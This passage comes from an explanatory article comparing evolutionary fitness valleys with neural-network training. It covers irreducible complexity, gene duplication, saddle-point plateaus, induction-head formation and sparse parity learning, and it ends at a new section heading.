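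A different kind of extra parameter does remove such minima. Zimmermann and colleagues added a linear skip, a set of trainable weights that connect the inputs directly to the output (only two weights for two inputs). A ReLU neuron's output is half its weighted input plus half the absolute value of that input. The skip can represent the first half, and the rest is easier to fit. With the skip, no bad minima remain among students that are at least as wide as the teacher and have no negative output weights. The proof requires the teacher to have positive output weights and input weights that lie in one plane.

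These results concern where minima exist, and Zimmermann and colleagues don't claim that gradient descent converges to a solution. They used AI extensively to find the proofs and report that Lean, a proof checker, has verified them. Their results suggest that the number of added parameters can matter less than what those parameters allow the network to compute.

### Channels that run to infinity

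Martinelli and colleagues also found routes, which they call channels, that gradually become parallel to the lines that splitting creates but aren't necessarily near them. Along a channel, two neurons' input weights become more and more alike while their output weights grow without limit in opposite directions. The loss keeps falling, but ever more slowly.

To see what the neurons compute, let their input weights be w + εΔ and w − εΔ, where Δ is a fixed direction and ε is small. If their output weights are a/(2ε) and −a/(2ε), their combined output is

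a[σ((w + εΔ)·x) − σ((w − εΔ)·x)]/(2ε)

As ε shrinks, this approaches a(Δ·x)σ′(w·x), where σ′ is the slope of σ. The pair becomes a gated linear unit, in which σ′(w·x) controls how much of Δ·x gets through. A single neuron of the original kind can't do this. In one of Martinelli and colleagues' examples, the best possible solution lies infinitely far along a channel.

Training can't get there. The remaining possible reduction in loss is proportional to ε², so it shrinks by three-quarters each time the output weights double. Curvature across the channel also grows in proportion to 1/ε², so gradient descent with a fixed learning rate stops making progress at the edge of stability. Doubling the output weights would require a learning rate four times smaller.

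Training that stops in a channel can appear to have reached an ordinary flat minimum. Martinelli and colleagues trained 4,420 small networks from random starting weights and found that, on every dataset, the networks had a substantial probability of reaching channels, with losses similar to those at ordinary minima. They expect large models to have channels too, but have not yet measured how common these are.

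### How this compares with evolution

In evolution, an extradimensional bypass may use a new locus, which adds a few alleles. A new neuron with 100 inputs adds 101 continuous weights, or 102 with a bias. In both cases, the old landscape is still a slice of the new one, and a peak or minimum in that slice may have a way out through the added dimensions. The larger landscape can also have new peaks or minima.

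A new neuron has no effect on the loss if its output weight is zero or if it comes from an exact split. A duplicated gene can also be neutral, but it isn't always. The closest counterpart to gene duplication is a training method that splits neurons when progress stops and then moves the copies apart. Most developers instead choose the width before training begins, so the extra neurons change the landscape from the start rather than opening a route out of a minimum that a narrower network has already reached.

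The resources needed for extra parts also affect the two landscapes differently. Extra neurons need memory and computing time, but the usual loss doesn't include either. An organism uses its own resources to make extra DNA and proteins, which can reduce its fitness before the new part does anything useful. Developers can add a similar burden to the loss by penalizing large weights. Martinelli and colleagues note that even a small penalty would keep training from reaching the best solution in their example.

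Gradient descent usually finds the exit more easily than an evolving population does. Backpropagation calculates the slopes for all 101 new weights together, whereas a population has to wait for the right mutation. In the earlier example's population of 100,000, with a mutation rate of one in a million, a particular mutation arises about once every 10 generations. Even if it raises fitness by 10 per cent, it survives drift only about one time in five, so the population would wait about 50 generations for a copy that spreads.

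However, the gradient measures only first-order slopes. If two neurons start with the same input and output weights, they get the same updates and stay identical, so gradient descent can't use an exit that requires them to become different. Random starting weights avoid this problem, but they don't help once a network reaches a flat minimum like the one with inactive neurons, where all the slopes are zero. By contrast, a population on a neutral network keeps moving by drift and may eventually reach an exit.

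## How does evolution build parts that only work together?

Some biological systems stop working if they lose any one part. Evolution can build such a system one part at a time without crossing a wide fitness valley, because a part that is essential now may have been useful but not essential, or had no effect, when it first appeared. A valley seems unavoidable if we assume that the parts were useless until all of them were present.

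### How a useful part becomes essential

In *Genetic Variability, Twin Hybrids and Constant Hybrids* (1918), the American geneticist Hermann Muller proposed that many characters were "originally merely an asset" and became necessary only after other characters had changed to depend on them. He used this idea to argue that many mutations should be lethal. *The Mullerian Two-Step* (Theobald, 2006) summarizes it as adding a part and then making it necessary. In 1939 Muller used the same idea to explain why evolution is hard to reverse. New mutations only have to work with the genes already present, so some come to rely on a recent addition, and the organism can then no longer do without it.

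Suppose a bacterium can't live without an enzyme, A, which has a loop that holds it in its working shape. The bacterium's fitness is 1.00, and three changes follow:

1. The gene for another protein duplicates. The spare copy makes a protein, B, that has no effect, so fitness stays at 1.00.
2. A mutation makes B stick to A and steady it. A works slightly better, and fitness rises to 1.03.
3. A loses its loop, which it doesn't need while B is attached. The shorter protein is cheaper to make, and fitness rises to 1.04.

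The bacterium now dies if it loses either A or B, although no step along the way lowered its fitness. This is simple sign epistasis, because losing the loop is fatal without B but helpful with it, while the mutation that makes B stick to A is helpful whether or not A has its loop.

Removing B from the finished pair leaves a shortened A on its own, a genotype that the population never passed through. This genotype dies, but that rules out only the route in which A lost its loop before B arrived. The population took another route, in which B arrived while A still had its loop. To lose B now, the population would first have to regain the loop.

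### Scaffolds, borrowed parts and duplicate genes

Sometimes the part that made a route possible has disappeared. Theobald gives the example of a bridge made of three stones in a row. Someone lays a flat slab across all three and later takes away the middle stone, which served as a scaffold. The slab now rests on the two outer stones, and removing any of these three pieces would make the bridge fail.

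Draper (2002), in *Irreducible Complexity and Darwinian Gradualism*, describes one way evolution could build parts that only work together. Part Z first does a job alone. Parts A and B are then added, and each improves how well the job is done. Z is later lost, which leaves A and B dependent on each other. Selection can favour the loss of Z if the system works better or uses less energy without it.

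Parts can also come from a system that did something else. In mammals, three small bones carry sound from the eardrum to the inner ear, and hearing fails if any one of them is missing. Two of these bones were once part of the reptilian jaw, and the third came from a reptilian ear that worked differently. Fossils show the jaw bones shrinking and moving backwards over several million years. All three bones were useful before mammalian hearing depended on them.

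Gene duplication offers another route. If a gene with two functions duplicates, each copy can lose a different function without harm, because the other copy still performs it. The organism then needs both copies. But after one copy loses a function, either copy can lose the second function. Both copies become essential only if the intact copy loses it, since the damaged copy would become useless without its remaining function. If the two losses are equally likely, both copies become essential half the time. Mutations that disable the damaged copy completely make it less likely that both become essential.

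### Dependence without benefit

Parts can become essential without ever improving anything. *The Constructive Neutral Evolution of Behaviour* (2025) defines constructive neutral evolution as a process in which a system comes to need more interactions between its components, with no increase in function and no need for positive selection. The example of A and B fits this definition if attaching B doesn't improve A and shortening A saves no resources. Fitness then stays at 1.00, but the bacterium still ends up needing both proteins.

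The important step is when B attaches to A, which makes certain mutations in A harmless before they occur. Biologists call this presuppression. *Domestication of self-splicing introns during eukaryogenesis* compares what follows to a ratchet. A can become independent again, but this is unlikely because more mutations increase its dependence on B than reduce it.

The ratchet can be strong. Suppose ten positions in A can each hold one of two amino acids, one that works with or without B and one that works only while B is attached. If mutations in both directions are equally common and neutral, each position holds each amino acid half the time. All ten hold the one that works without B only 1/2¹⁰ of the time, or about 0.1 per cent.

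Selection can interfere with this process, because an extra protein takes energy and materials to make. *Non-Darwinian Molecular Biology* (2022) points out that weak selection removes parts with no function inefficiently, which gives those parts time to become necessary. Neutral and beneficial steps can also alternate. According to *Constructive Neutral Evolution 20 Years Later* (2021), the proteins that make up vertebrate haemoglobin may first have joined in pairs without any benefit. When they later formed groups of four, they immediately gained useful properties, such as cooperativity, in which binding one oxygen molecule makes it easier to bind the next.

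### Behe's argument from irreducible complexity

In his 1996 book *Darwin's Black Box*, the American biochemist Michael Behe argued that some molecular machines are very unlikely to have evolved gradually. He accepts that species share common ancestors and disputes only how they evolved. He calls a system irreducibly complex if it has several well-matched, interacting parts that contribute to its basic function, and removing any one of them makes it effectively stop working. A mousetrap, for example, catches nothing if its spring, hammer, catch, holding bar or platform is missing.

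Draper breaks the argument down roughly as follows:

1. Some biochemical systems are irreducibly complex and have many parts. Behe's examples include blood clotting and the flagellum, a rotating filament that bacteria use to swim.
2. Gradual evolution could produce such a system directly, by improving the same function performed by the same mechanism, or indirectly, through a change of function or mechanism.
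3. A direct route is impossible, because a precursor that lacks a part doesn't work.
4. An indirect route is possible, but its likelihood falls steeply as the system becomes more complex.
5. Gradual evolution therefore very probably did not produce these systems.

Behe then infers that an intelligent designer made these systems. Biologists have overwhelmingly rejected this conclusion, and Draper sets it aside because Behe does little to defend it. Behe's argument against gradual evolution is separate, and critics have attacked several of its premises.

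### What the replies establish

Muller's explanation contradicts the premise that direct routes are impossible. The other parts of a system may have been different in the past, so a precursor need not have been the present system with a part missing. The evolutionary biologist H. Allen Orr raised this objection in 1996.

Behe (2001), in *Reply to My Critics*, conceded that his definition was ambiguous and limited it to systems whose mechanism necessarily requires several parts. He argued that a flagellum needs at least a paddle, a rotor and a motor, so no single part could have done the job, even badly, before others were added. He also acknowledged that his definition concerns removing parts from a working system, whereas evolution would have to assemble them.

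The narrower definition avoids Orr's objection but weakens Behe's argument in another way. Draper notes that Behe shows only a few components of each system to be necessary, even when the system has dozens. A change of function could have produced a small working core, and direct improvements could then have added the rest. To rule this out, Behe would have to show that the core is too complex to arise indirectly.

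Attempts to show that Behe's systems have removable parts have had mixed success. Some bacteria have working flagella with 33 proteins, though Behe had said that a flagellum needs more than forty. But the biochemist Russell Doolittle mistakenly claimed that mice were practically normal without two proteins, one that forms blood clots and one that helps dissolve them. Behe checked the original study and found that these mice couldn't form clots and suffered from bleeding. His correction supports his claim that the clotting protein is essential, though it doesn't show how clotting evolved.

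Behe thinks indirect routes are unlikely mainly because the parts fit each other so closely. Someone building a mousetrap from a crowbar, a clock spring and other things in a garage would have to reshape them all before the trap could catch anything. Draper replies that poorly matched parts might work a little at first and then improve together. A system could also evolve from one that already used most of the same parts for another purpose. These replies show that Behe has not excluded gradual evolution, but they don't establish how any of his systems evolved. That would require evidence of the intermediate stages and what they did.

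One experiment often cited against Behe provides less of this evidence than it seems to. Barry Hall deleted the *E. coli* gene for an enzyme that splits the sugar lactose, and the bacteria evolved a replacement. The biologist Kenneth Miller presented this as the evolution of an irreducibly complex system. But Behe points out that the other parts of the system were still there and that the replacement enzyme could already split lactose slightly. Hall also had to add a chemical to make the bacteria produce the protein that brings lactose into the cell. The experiment therefore shows that evolution can replace one part of a system, but not that it can assemble several. Hall suggested that other versions of the replacement enzyme either didn't work or lay beyond a deep fitness valley that evolution had not crossed in two billion years.

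### A complex function in digital organisms

Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003), in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, traced every step towards a function with many interdependent parts. They used digital organisms, whose genomes were lists of instructions drawn from 26 kinds. The ancestor had 50 instructions and could copy itself but perform no logic functions. Organisms that evolved any of nine logic functions received extra processing time, which let them reproduce faster.

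The most complex function was EQU, short for "equals", which compares two strings of 32 bits and outputs a 1 wherever they match. The only logic instruction available was NAND, which outputs 0 if both inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise. EQU needs at least five NAND operations, coordinated by other instructions, and the shortest program the researchers could write for it had 19 instructions. Performing EQU gave an organism 32 times as much processing time, compared with twice as much for the simplest functions.

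| Functions rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| All except one or two simpler ones | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| Only EQU | 50 | 0 |

Simpler functions were clearly important, but no particular one was necessary. When only EQU was rewarded, no population evolved it, even though these populations produced an average of 21.5 million genotypes, compared with 12.2 million when all nine functions were rewarded.

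The researchers examined one successful population in detail. The line of descent leading to EQU had 111 steps, of which 45 raised fitness, 48 were neutral and 18 lowered it. Most of the harmful steps reduced fitness by less than 3 per cent, but two cut it by more than half. One of those two came immediately before EQU and destroyed the ability to perform NAND. Only two organisms had this genotype, but one of them produced the mutation that completed EQU. When the researchers reversed the harmful mutation in the first organism with EQU, it lost EQU, so the population had crossed a valley, much as in stochastic tunnelling. EQU depended on a harmful mutation one step earlier in 3 of the 23 successful populations.

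The first organism with EQU in this population had 60 instructions, and disabling any one of 35 of them destroyed the function. Yet it differed from its parent by only one mutation. Of the 35 instructions, 22 were also necessary for simpler functions, which explains how selection could preserve them before EQU existed.

This result counts against Behe's premise that indirect routes become very unlikely as complexity increases, since nearly half the populations evolved a function with dozens of necessary parts by such a route. But Lenski and colleagues had designed an environment that rewarded a series of simpler functions. They anticipated the objection that they had "stacked the deck" and answered that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediates. Their experiment is strong evidence that evolution can build complex functions when such intermediates exist, but experiments on digital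 organisms can't establish whether they existed for a flagellum.

### A third protein in a fungal pump

*Evolution of increased complexity in a molecular machine* (Finnigan, Hanson-Smith and colleagues, 2012) reconstructs how a real molecular machine acquired an extra essential part. The machine, the V-ATPase, is a pump that moves protons across membranes to make compartments inside cells acidic. Part of it is a rotating ring of proteins. In animals, the ring consists of one copy of a protein called Vma16 and several copies of a related protein, Vma3. In fungi, the ring also needs one copy of a third protein, Vma11, which fits only between Vma16 and Vma3.

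Vma3 and Vma11 come from a single gene that duplicated before the last common ancestor of all fungi, which lived about 800 million years ago. The researchers used 139 related protein sequences from living species to infer the most likely sequences of the ancestral proteins. They then made genes for these proteins and put them into yeast that lacked parts of the ring. Such yeast can't grow when calcium chloride levels are high, so if it grew, the ancestral protein could do the missing part's job.

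The single ancestor of Vma3 and Vma11 restored growth in yeast that lacked either protein, and partly restored it in yeast that lacked both. Together with the ancestor of Vma16, it also rescued yeast that lacked all three proteins, so two ancestral proteins could replace the three modern ones. After the duplication, the early Vma3 and Vma11 could each replace only their own modern version.

To find out why, the researchers attached the ancestral proteins to either side of Vma16. The protein from before the duplication worked on both sides, but the early Vma3 worked on only one side and the early Vma11 only on the other. Each had lost the ability to bind in a position the other could still fill, so the ring could no longer close without both.

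Very few mutations were enough to produce most of this dependence. The early Vma3 and Vma11 differed from their common ancestor by 25 and 31 amino acids. But adding just one of the Vma11 changes to the ancestor stopped it from replacing Vma3, and adding one of the Vma3 changes greatly reduced the ancestor's ability to replace Vma11. Either mutation would have damaged the ring when there was only one gene, but after the duplication the other copy could compensate.

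Finnigan and colleagues found no sign that Vma11 had gained a new function in the ring, but they acknowledge that specialization may have increased fitness. The mutation that stopped the ancestor from replacing Vma3 also made it better at replacing Vma11. The evidence for how the dependence arose is therefore stronger than the evidence that it was neutral. The experiment starts from a ring that already worked with two kinds of protein, so it does not explain where that ring came from. Finnigan and colleagues describe a ring of six proteins, and the ring has eight or ten in later accounts, but their explanation depends on which proteins can bind each other, not on the total number.

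The same kind of change may have happened many times. *Recurrent sequence evolution after independent gene duplication* (2020) reports at least eight duplications of the Vma3 gene besides the fungal one, after which the copies diverged in a similar way. This suggests that the fungal ring did not need an unusually lucky combination of mutations. Researchers would have to test the other proteins in cells to find out whether both copies became essential in those cases too.

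## How does gradient descent build circuits of interdependent parts?

Gradient descent can build interdependent parts by growing weak versions of all of them at once. A weak version of one part makes a weak version of its partner slightly useful, so gradient descent has a slope to follow before either part works properly. If many parts depend on one another, the slope is very gentle, and the loss can stay on a plateau for a long time before it suddenly falls. Training is much faster if partial versions of the computation also lower the loss.

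### Two weights that need each other

Suppose a network has two weights whose product should be 1, and its loss is

ℓ = ½(1 − w₁w₂)²

If either weight is zero, the loss is ½ whatever the value of the other. If each weight could only be 0 or 1, like a part that is either absent or present, changing one weight from (0, 0) would not lower the loss.

With continuous weights, the origin is a saddle point. The loss near it is about ½ − w₁w₂, which falls if both weights move in the same direction and rises if they move in opposite directions. Gradient descent with small steps follows the equations

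dw₁/dt = w₂(1 − w₁w₂) and dw₂/dt = w₁(1 − w₁w₂)

Here t is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. If both weights start at a small value ε, they grow exponentially, and their product reaches ½ at t ≈ ln(1/ε). For ε = 0.01, that is t ≈ 4.6, or about 460 steps with a learning rate of 0.01.

The two weights can start with opposite signs. If w₁ starts at 0.01 and w₂ at −0.005, w₂ rises through zero and then grows together with w₁. Gradient descent ends at the saddle only if the weights start with w₂ = −w₁.

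A population could also improve two parts together if mutations made small changes to each, but the gains might be too small for selection to act on. Raising w₁ from 0.01 to 0.02 while w₂ is 0.01 lowers the loss by only 0.0001. If fitness rose by the same amount, drift would outweigh selection in populations well below 10,000. Gradient descent without noise follows any slope, however gentle.

### Three or more factors

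With three weights, the loss becomes ½(1 − w₁w₂w₃)², and its saddle at the origin has no curvature. The slope for each weight depends on the product of the other two. If all three weights start at ε, each weight w grows at a rate of about w², so escaping the saddle takes about 1/ε time units, or 100 for ε = 0.01.

Most of this time passes without visible improvement. The weights double from 0.01 to 0.02 in the first 50 time units and reach 0.1 after 90, when the loss has fallen by only 0.2 per cent. The product of the weights reaches ½ about 9 units later, so the loss falls suddenly even though the weights have been growing all along.

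Each additional factor makes escape take much longer. When every factor starts at 0.01, escape takes about 5,000 time units with four factors and more than 300,000 with five. Larger starting weights greatly shorten this time. When three factors all start at 0.5, their product reaches ½ in about one time unit.

A penalty on each part can turn the plateau into a barrier. One such penalty is ½λ times the sum of the squared weights. With two factors, the origin remains a saddle as long as λ is below 1. With three, any penalty makes the origin a local minimum, and equal weights grow only if they start above about λ. If they start at 0.01 and λ is 0.02, they shrink to zero. This is close to a fitness valley, because the parts increase the loss before they are useful together.

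### Learning one pattern at a time

The same equations describe deep linear networks, which are larger networks whose neurons only add up their weighted inputs. The whole network can compute only weighted sums of its inputs, but the weights of its layers multiply, so it also has plateaus. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, divided the relationship between the network's inputs and outputs into independent patterns, or modes. With one hidden layer and suitable starting weights, each mode trains separately, like a pair of weights a and b with the loss ½(s − ab)², where s is the mode's strength.

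The time needed to learn a mode is roughly inversely proportional to its strength. If the weights start at 0.01, the network has half learned a mode of strength 1 after 4.6 time units and a mode of strength 0.25 after 15.6. The loss therefore falls, levels off and falls again. Saxe and colleagues found that their formula also gave a reasonable approximation when training started from small random weights. A network with nonlinear neurons behaved similarly on the same task, but they warn that this similarity probably depends on the task.

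In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) extended this explanation to other kinds of network. They count a network's units, which may be neurons, attention heads or convolutional kernels (small image filters). Like duplicated neurons, units with identical weights stay identical during training, so the network behaves as if it had fewer units. A unit whose weights are all zero can also stay inactive during training.

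As with neuron splitting, the best solution for a small network can be a saddle point for a larger one. Training slows down near this saddle, then leaves it by bringing one or a few more units into use. The network moves from saddle to saddle in this way, so it tends to learn simple functions, meaning those that need few units, before complex ones. This tendency is called a simplicity bias.

Zhang and colleagues found two reasons why a network might add units gradually. In linear networks, the data make some patterns grow faster than others. In a simplified form of attention, differences between the starting weights matter more, because each attention head grows at a rate roughly proportional to the square of its current strength. If two heads start at 0.010 and 0.008 and follow dv/dt = v², the weaker has reached only 0.038 when the stronger reaches 1. With exponential growth, it would have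 reached 0.8.

The researchers used this difference to make predictions, which they confirmed in simulations. Adding attention heads shortened the plateaus because the strongest heads then started at more similar strengths. Adding neurons to a linear network had little effect on the plateaus. Making all the patterns equally strong removed the later plateaus in linear networks but only shortened them in the attention model.

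The way a network divides a computation between its weights can also change how it learns. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) describes earlier results on two forms of simplified attention. One merges two of the weight matrices into one, and its loss falls in a single sharp drop during training. The other keeps them separate and learns one pattern at a time.

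Networks with large random starting weights generally don't show saddle-to-saddle learning, and networks whose neurons use the S-shaped function tanh probably don't either. Zhang and colleagues' analysis of the order of learning covers only two-layer networks and is partly heuristic, although many deeper networks behaved similarly in their simulations. In a related result, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026) proved in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* that when a deep ReLU network has small starting weights, the best direction for leaving the saddle at the origin has one dominant pattern in each of the deeper layers.

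Simplicity bias can also prevent a complex circuit from forming. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) reports experiments in which networks relied only on a simple feature, even though each of several complex features also predicted the answer perfectly. This would be expected if the simple feature lowered the loss so much that little slope remained towards learning the others.

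### Staircase functions and leap complexity

Whether a network can learn a complicated function quickly depends partly on whether the function contains simpler steps. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, studied functions of d inputs in which only a few inputs matter and the network has to find out which. If each input is +1 or −1, one such function is the product z₁z₂z₃z₄. Another is the staircase

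z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄

Both functions contain the same product of four variables, but the staircase is much easier to learn. With 100 inputs, the staircase's slope towards z₁ is initially about a thousand times as strong as the lone product's slope towards its four variables. Once the network responds to z₁, the term z₁z₂ provides a strong slope towards z₂, and the remaining variables follow in the same way.

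Abbe and colleagues measure this difference by a function's leap. The leap is the largest number of new variables that any term adds when the terms are ordered to keep that number as small as possible. They conjecture that learning a function with leap L takes about d^(L−1) training steps, or about d steps if L is 1. The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Function | Leap | Training steps | Steps for d = 100 |
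|---|---|---|---|
| z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 4 | d³ | 1,000,000 |
| z₁ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 3 | d² | 10,000 |
| z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 1 | d | 100 |

In one experiment, researchers trained a network with 300 neurons on a function of 100 inputs, 14 of which affected the output. The function had four terms, which added one, four, four and five new inputs. The error fell in stages as the network learned each term, and the longest plateau came before it learned the term that added five.

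The researchers proved a version of the rule for certain functions and two-layer networks whose inputs follow a normal distribution. Their proof applies to networks trained one layer at a time with limits on the size of the weights, which isn't how developers usually train them. The general rule remains a conjecture, and it has exceptions for special combinations of coefficients.

The lower-order terms help much as scaffolds do in evolution, except that they remain part of the function. They also resemble the simpler logic functions that helped digital organisms evolve EQU. In both cases, the objective has to reward partial progress.

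### How induction heads form

Induction heads are a well-studied example of interdependent parts in transformers. They help a model continue a pattern that has already appeared in its input. Suppose a text mentions "Ada Lovelace" and later repeats "Ada". If each name is a single token, the unit of text that a language model processes, the circuit predicts "Lovelace" in two steps:

1. At the position of "Lovelace", an attention head in an earlier layer records that the previous token was "Ada". This is called a previous-token head.
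2. When "Ada" appears again, an induction head in a later layer finds the position with that record and copies "Lovelace" into the prediction.

The induction head needs the record to find the right position, and the record is presumably of little use without the induction head. In language models, induction heads appear at around the same time as a sudden fall in the loss. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also reports that in-context learning, the ability to use patterns and examples in the input without further training, improves sharply when they appear. Experiments that remove induction heads from small attention-only models show that the heads contribute to in-context learning, but don't explain why they appear so suddenly.

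*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) studied this in small transformers with two layers of attention heads. Each input contained pictures of two handwritten characters, each with a random label, followed by one of the characters again. The model had to give that character's label. It first learned to guess between the two labels in the input, which was right half the time. After a plateau, its accuracy rose quickly to 99.99 per cent, and it also succeeded with characters it had not seen in training.

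The researchers then made some parts of the circuit work perfectly from the start of training, which they call clamping, and watched how the model learned the rest. In the table, "recording" means storing the previous token, "matching" means finding the right position, and "copying" means sending the label to the output.

| Parts that worked from the start | Parts left to learn | How the loss fell |
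|---|---|---|
| None | recording, matching, copying | plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 steps |
| Recording | matching, copying | sharper drop, over about 75,000 steps |
| Copying | recording, matching | short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 steps |
| Recording and matching | copying | smoothly, with no plateau |
| Recording and copying | matching | almost smoothly |

When only one part was left to learn, the model learned it without a sudden change. Singh and colleagues conclude that the sudden drop probably comes from three parts that each depend on the others. They illustrate this with a product of three vectors, which has the same kind of saddle as the three-weight example. Clamping provides stronger evidence than timing alone because it shows how training responds when the model has different things to learn.

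It also explained why the circuit formed later on some data. Using more characters delayed the sudden drop in loss by slowing the learning of matching but not of copying. Using more labels delayed it by slowing copying instead.

All eight heads in the second layer behaved to some extent like induction heads. The strongest could solve 98 per cent of the examples alone, and without it the other seven together did about as well. Any one of the eight could also learn the task if the researchers switched off the others throughout training, but it took longer, so the extra heads made learning faster.

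These results come from small models and artificial data, so language models may form induction heads somewhat differently. Predicting real text also requires many other skills, some of which could provide useful steps towards the circuit.

### Sparse parity and hidden progress

The sparse parity problem is a much harder test because it has no simpler steps. Each input is a string of n random bits, written as +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of k of them. The input doesn't show which k bits matter. The product of any other set of bits matches the answer only half the time, so finding three of four relevant bits gives no better predictions than finding none.

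Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) found in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* that many kinds of network could still learn such functions. They tested inputs of n = 10, 20 and 30 bits, of which k = 2, 3 or 4 were relevant. Each of the 15 network designs in their main set solved every problem in at least a fifth of the trials when the learning rate was suitable. The number of steps grew roughly as a power of n, with an exponent proportional to k, which is close to a theoretical limit for methods that learn from noisy averages over the data. For larger n, however, the number of steps grew faster than this power law.

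In most cases, the error stayed close to that of random guessing for a long time and then fell quickly. Even so, training does not seem to find the solution by random search, because a random search would sometimes succeed almost immediately, and none of the runs in a very large set of trials did. The time to success also depended much more on the starting weights than on which random examples the network saw.

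Barak and colleagues found that the gradient contains a weak signal about which bits matter. They illustrate this with a single ReLU neuron whose weights all start at 1. With 101 bits, four of them relevant, the average gradient is about 0.0004 in size for each relevant weight and 0.00001 for each irrelevant one. This difference is clear in the exact average, but a learner would need about three million random examples to reduce the noise to 0.0004. The signal is weaker when more bits are relevant.

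The network can therefore make progress long before its predictions improve. In the experiments, the weights moved gradually away from their starting values while the loss and accuracy stayed flat, which the paper calls hidden progress.

A simplified network shows why progress doesn't show in the loss. The network multiplies k weighted sums, each over a separate group of bits that contains one relevant bit. On average, the slope for each relevant weight is the product of the other relevant weights, as in the product examples. Barak and colleagues proved that if there are at least three relevant bits and the total number of bits, n, is large, such a network spends nearly all its training time with an error of at least 49 per cent.

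Making the network wider eventually stopped helping, so extra neurons did not act like independent parallel searches. With certain smaller training sets, the networks first memorized the examples and only much later learned to give correct answers for new ones, a delayed improvement called grokking.

### How the choice of examples changes parity

How hard parity is to learn also depends on the distribution of inputs. Barak and colleagues chose uniformly random bits to make the problem hard, and cite earlier work in which networks learned parities efficiently from other distributions.

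The problem can become much easier. Suppose each bit is +1 with probability ¾, so that its average is ½, and four bits are relevant. The covariance between the answer and a bit, which measures how strongly they vary together, is (½)³ − (½)⁵, or about 0.09, for a relevant bit and zero for an irrelevant one. A few hundred examples would begin to reveal the relevant bits, and the covariance doesn't shrink as irrelevant bits are added.

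The order of the examples could therefore matter a great deal. A developer could begin with biased bits, so that the network finds the relevant ones, and then switch to uniform bits. The function to be learned stays the same, but the early examples provide a gradient that is almost absent from the later ones. The method works only if the network still uses the relevant bits after the switch, and the developer must be able to choose the examples.

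## Is the difference in the landscape or in the search?

The landscape and the search both matter, but evolution's lack of a gradient matters less than it seems. On a smooth landscape, small random mutations and selection move a network in the same average direction as gradient descent, but more slowly, and how much more slowly depends on the landscape's shape. On a rugged landscape, the result depends heavily on whether the search ever accepts a change for the worse.

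### Six differences at once

A comparison between an evolving population and a network in training usually involves six differences at the same time.

| | Natural selection | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| Space | discrete genotypes | continuous weights |
| Dimensions | a few loci in most measured landscapes, billions in some genomes | thousands to billions of weights |
| Redundancy | neutral mutations | flat directions and reordered neurons |
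| Source of change | random mutation | the gradient |
| Candidates | many individuals | one setting of the weights |
| Objective | reproduction, often in a changing environment | a loss that developers choose |

Some of the experiments described earlier changed only one or two of these factors. Breaking up the neutral networks in a protein-folding model removed the valley-free paths, which isolates the effect of neutral mutations. Adding a neuron to Safran and Shamir's networks greatly reduced failures with gradient descent unchanged, but the new neuron added both dimensions and redundancy, so the result doesn't separate their effects.

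The objective strongly affects both kinds of search. Digital organisms evolved the EQU function only when simpler functions were also rewarded. Gradient descent learns a staircase function far faster than it learns the function's last term alone.

A small calculation separates the effect of continuity from that of dimension. In the earlier example of two weights with the loss ½(1 − w₁w₂)², the settings (−1, −1) and (1, 1) both have zero loss. We can add a second pair of weights, initially zero, and replace w₁w₂ in the loss with the sum of the two pairs' products. The table gives the lowest possible barrier between the two zero-loss settings of the first pair.

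| Values each weight can take | One pair | Two pairs |
|---|---|---|
| −1, 0 or 1 | ½ | ½ |
| any real number | ½ | 0 |

Removing the barrier takes both extra dimensions and continuous weights, because the second pair has to take over gradually while the first shrinks to zero, changes sign and grows again. Discrete weights don't allow this, so the barrier stays.

The landscape also can't be fully separated from the search, because the shape of a discrete landscape depends on which mutations are possible. Rodrigues, Silva and Vanneschi (2020), in *A Study of Fitness Landscapes for Neuroevolution*, evolved designs for image-recognition networks and used each design's training loss as its fitness. On handwritten digits, fitness changed fairly smoothly along walks that altered the settings of layers or of training, but more erratically along walks that added or removed layers. The images and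 the measure of fitness were the same, so the difference came from which designs counted as neighbours. The study took only ten walks of 30 steps for each kind of mutation, so the evidence is modest.

### Lande's equation

Traits such as body size can vary almost continuously even though genes are discrete, because many genes contribute a little to each. In the 1970s the geneticist Russell Lande described how the means of such traits change in one generation:

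Δz̄ = G∇ln W̄

Here z̄ is the list of trait means, W̄ is the population's mean fitness, and G is a matrix of the traits' heritable variances and covariances. Suppose longer legs raise fitness and wing length doesn't affect it, so that the gradient of ln W̄ is (0.1, 0). If each trait has a genetic variance of 1 and their covariance is 0.5, mean leg length increases by 0.1 and mean wing length by 0.05. Gradient descent has the same form, except that the sign is reversed and the learning rate replaces G.

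The two processes also share a stability limit. *Stability of equilibria in discrete-time modified-gradient systems and the multivariate breeder's equation* (Ridenhour, 2026) proves that a population that starts close enough to a peak stays near it, however the genetic covariance matrix G changes, if the genetic variance in every direction is at most 2/L, where L is an upper bound on how fast the gradient changes near the peak. Gradient descent has the same limit at the edge of stability.

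A population with too much variance can overshoot a peak or jump across a valley. In one of Ridenhour's examples, a population with about four times the permitted variance jumps from the slopes of one peak to those of a lower one in a single generation. But this requires a sharply curved surface. In the standard model, where fitness falls off from the optimum as a bell curve, the population always approaches the optimum without overshooting.

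W̄ is an average over the whole population, and averaging smooths the landscape. If fitness has regular ripples one unit apart, averaging over a normally distributed population with a standard deviation of half a unit reduces their height by more than 99 per cent. The population mean can then climb steadily where a single individual would meet one valley after another.

Ridenhour's theorems assume continuous traits, a fixed surface and no drift. Lande's derivation also requires normally distributed traits. The equation therefore doesn't cover a population waiting for two particular mutations at two particular loci.

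### Mutation and selection without a gradient

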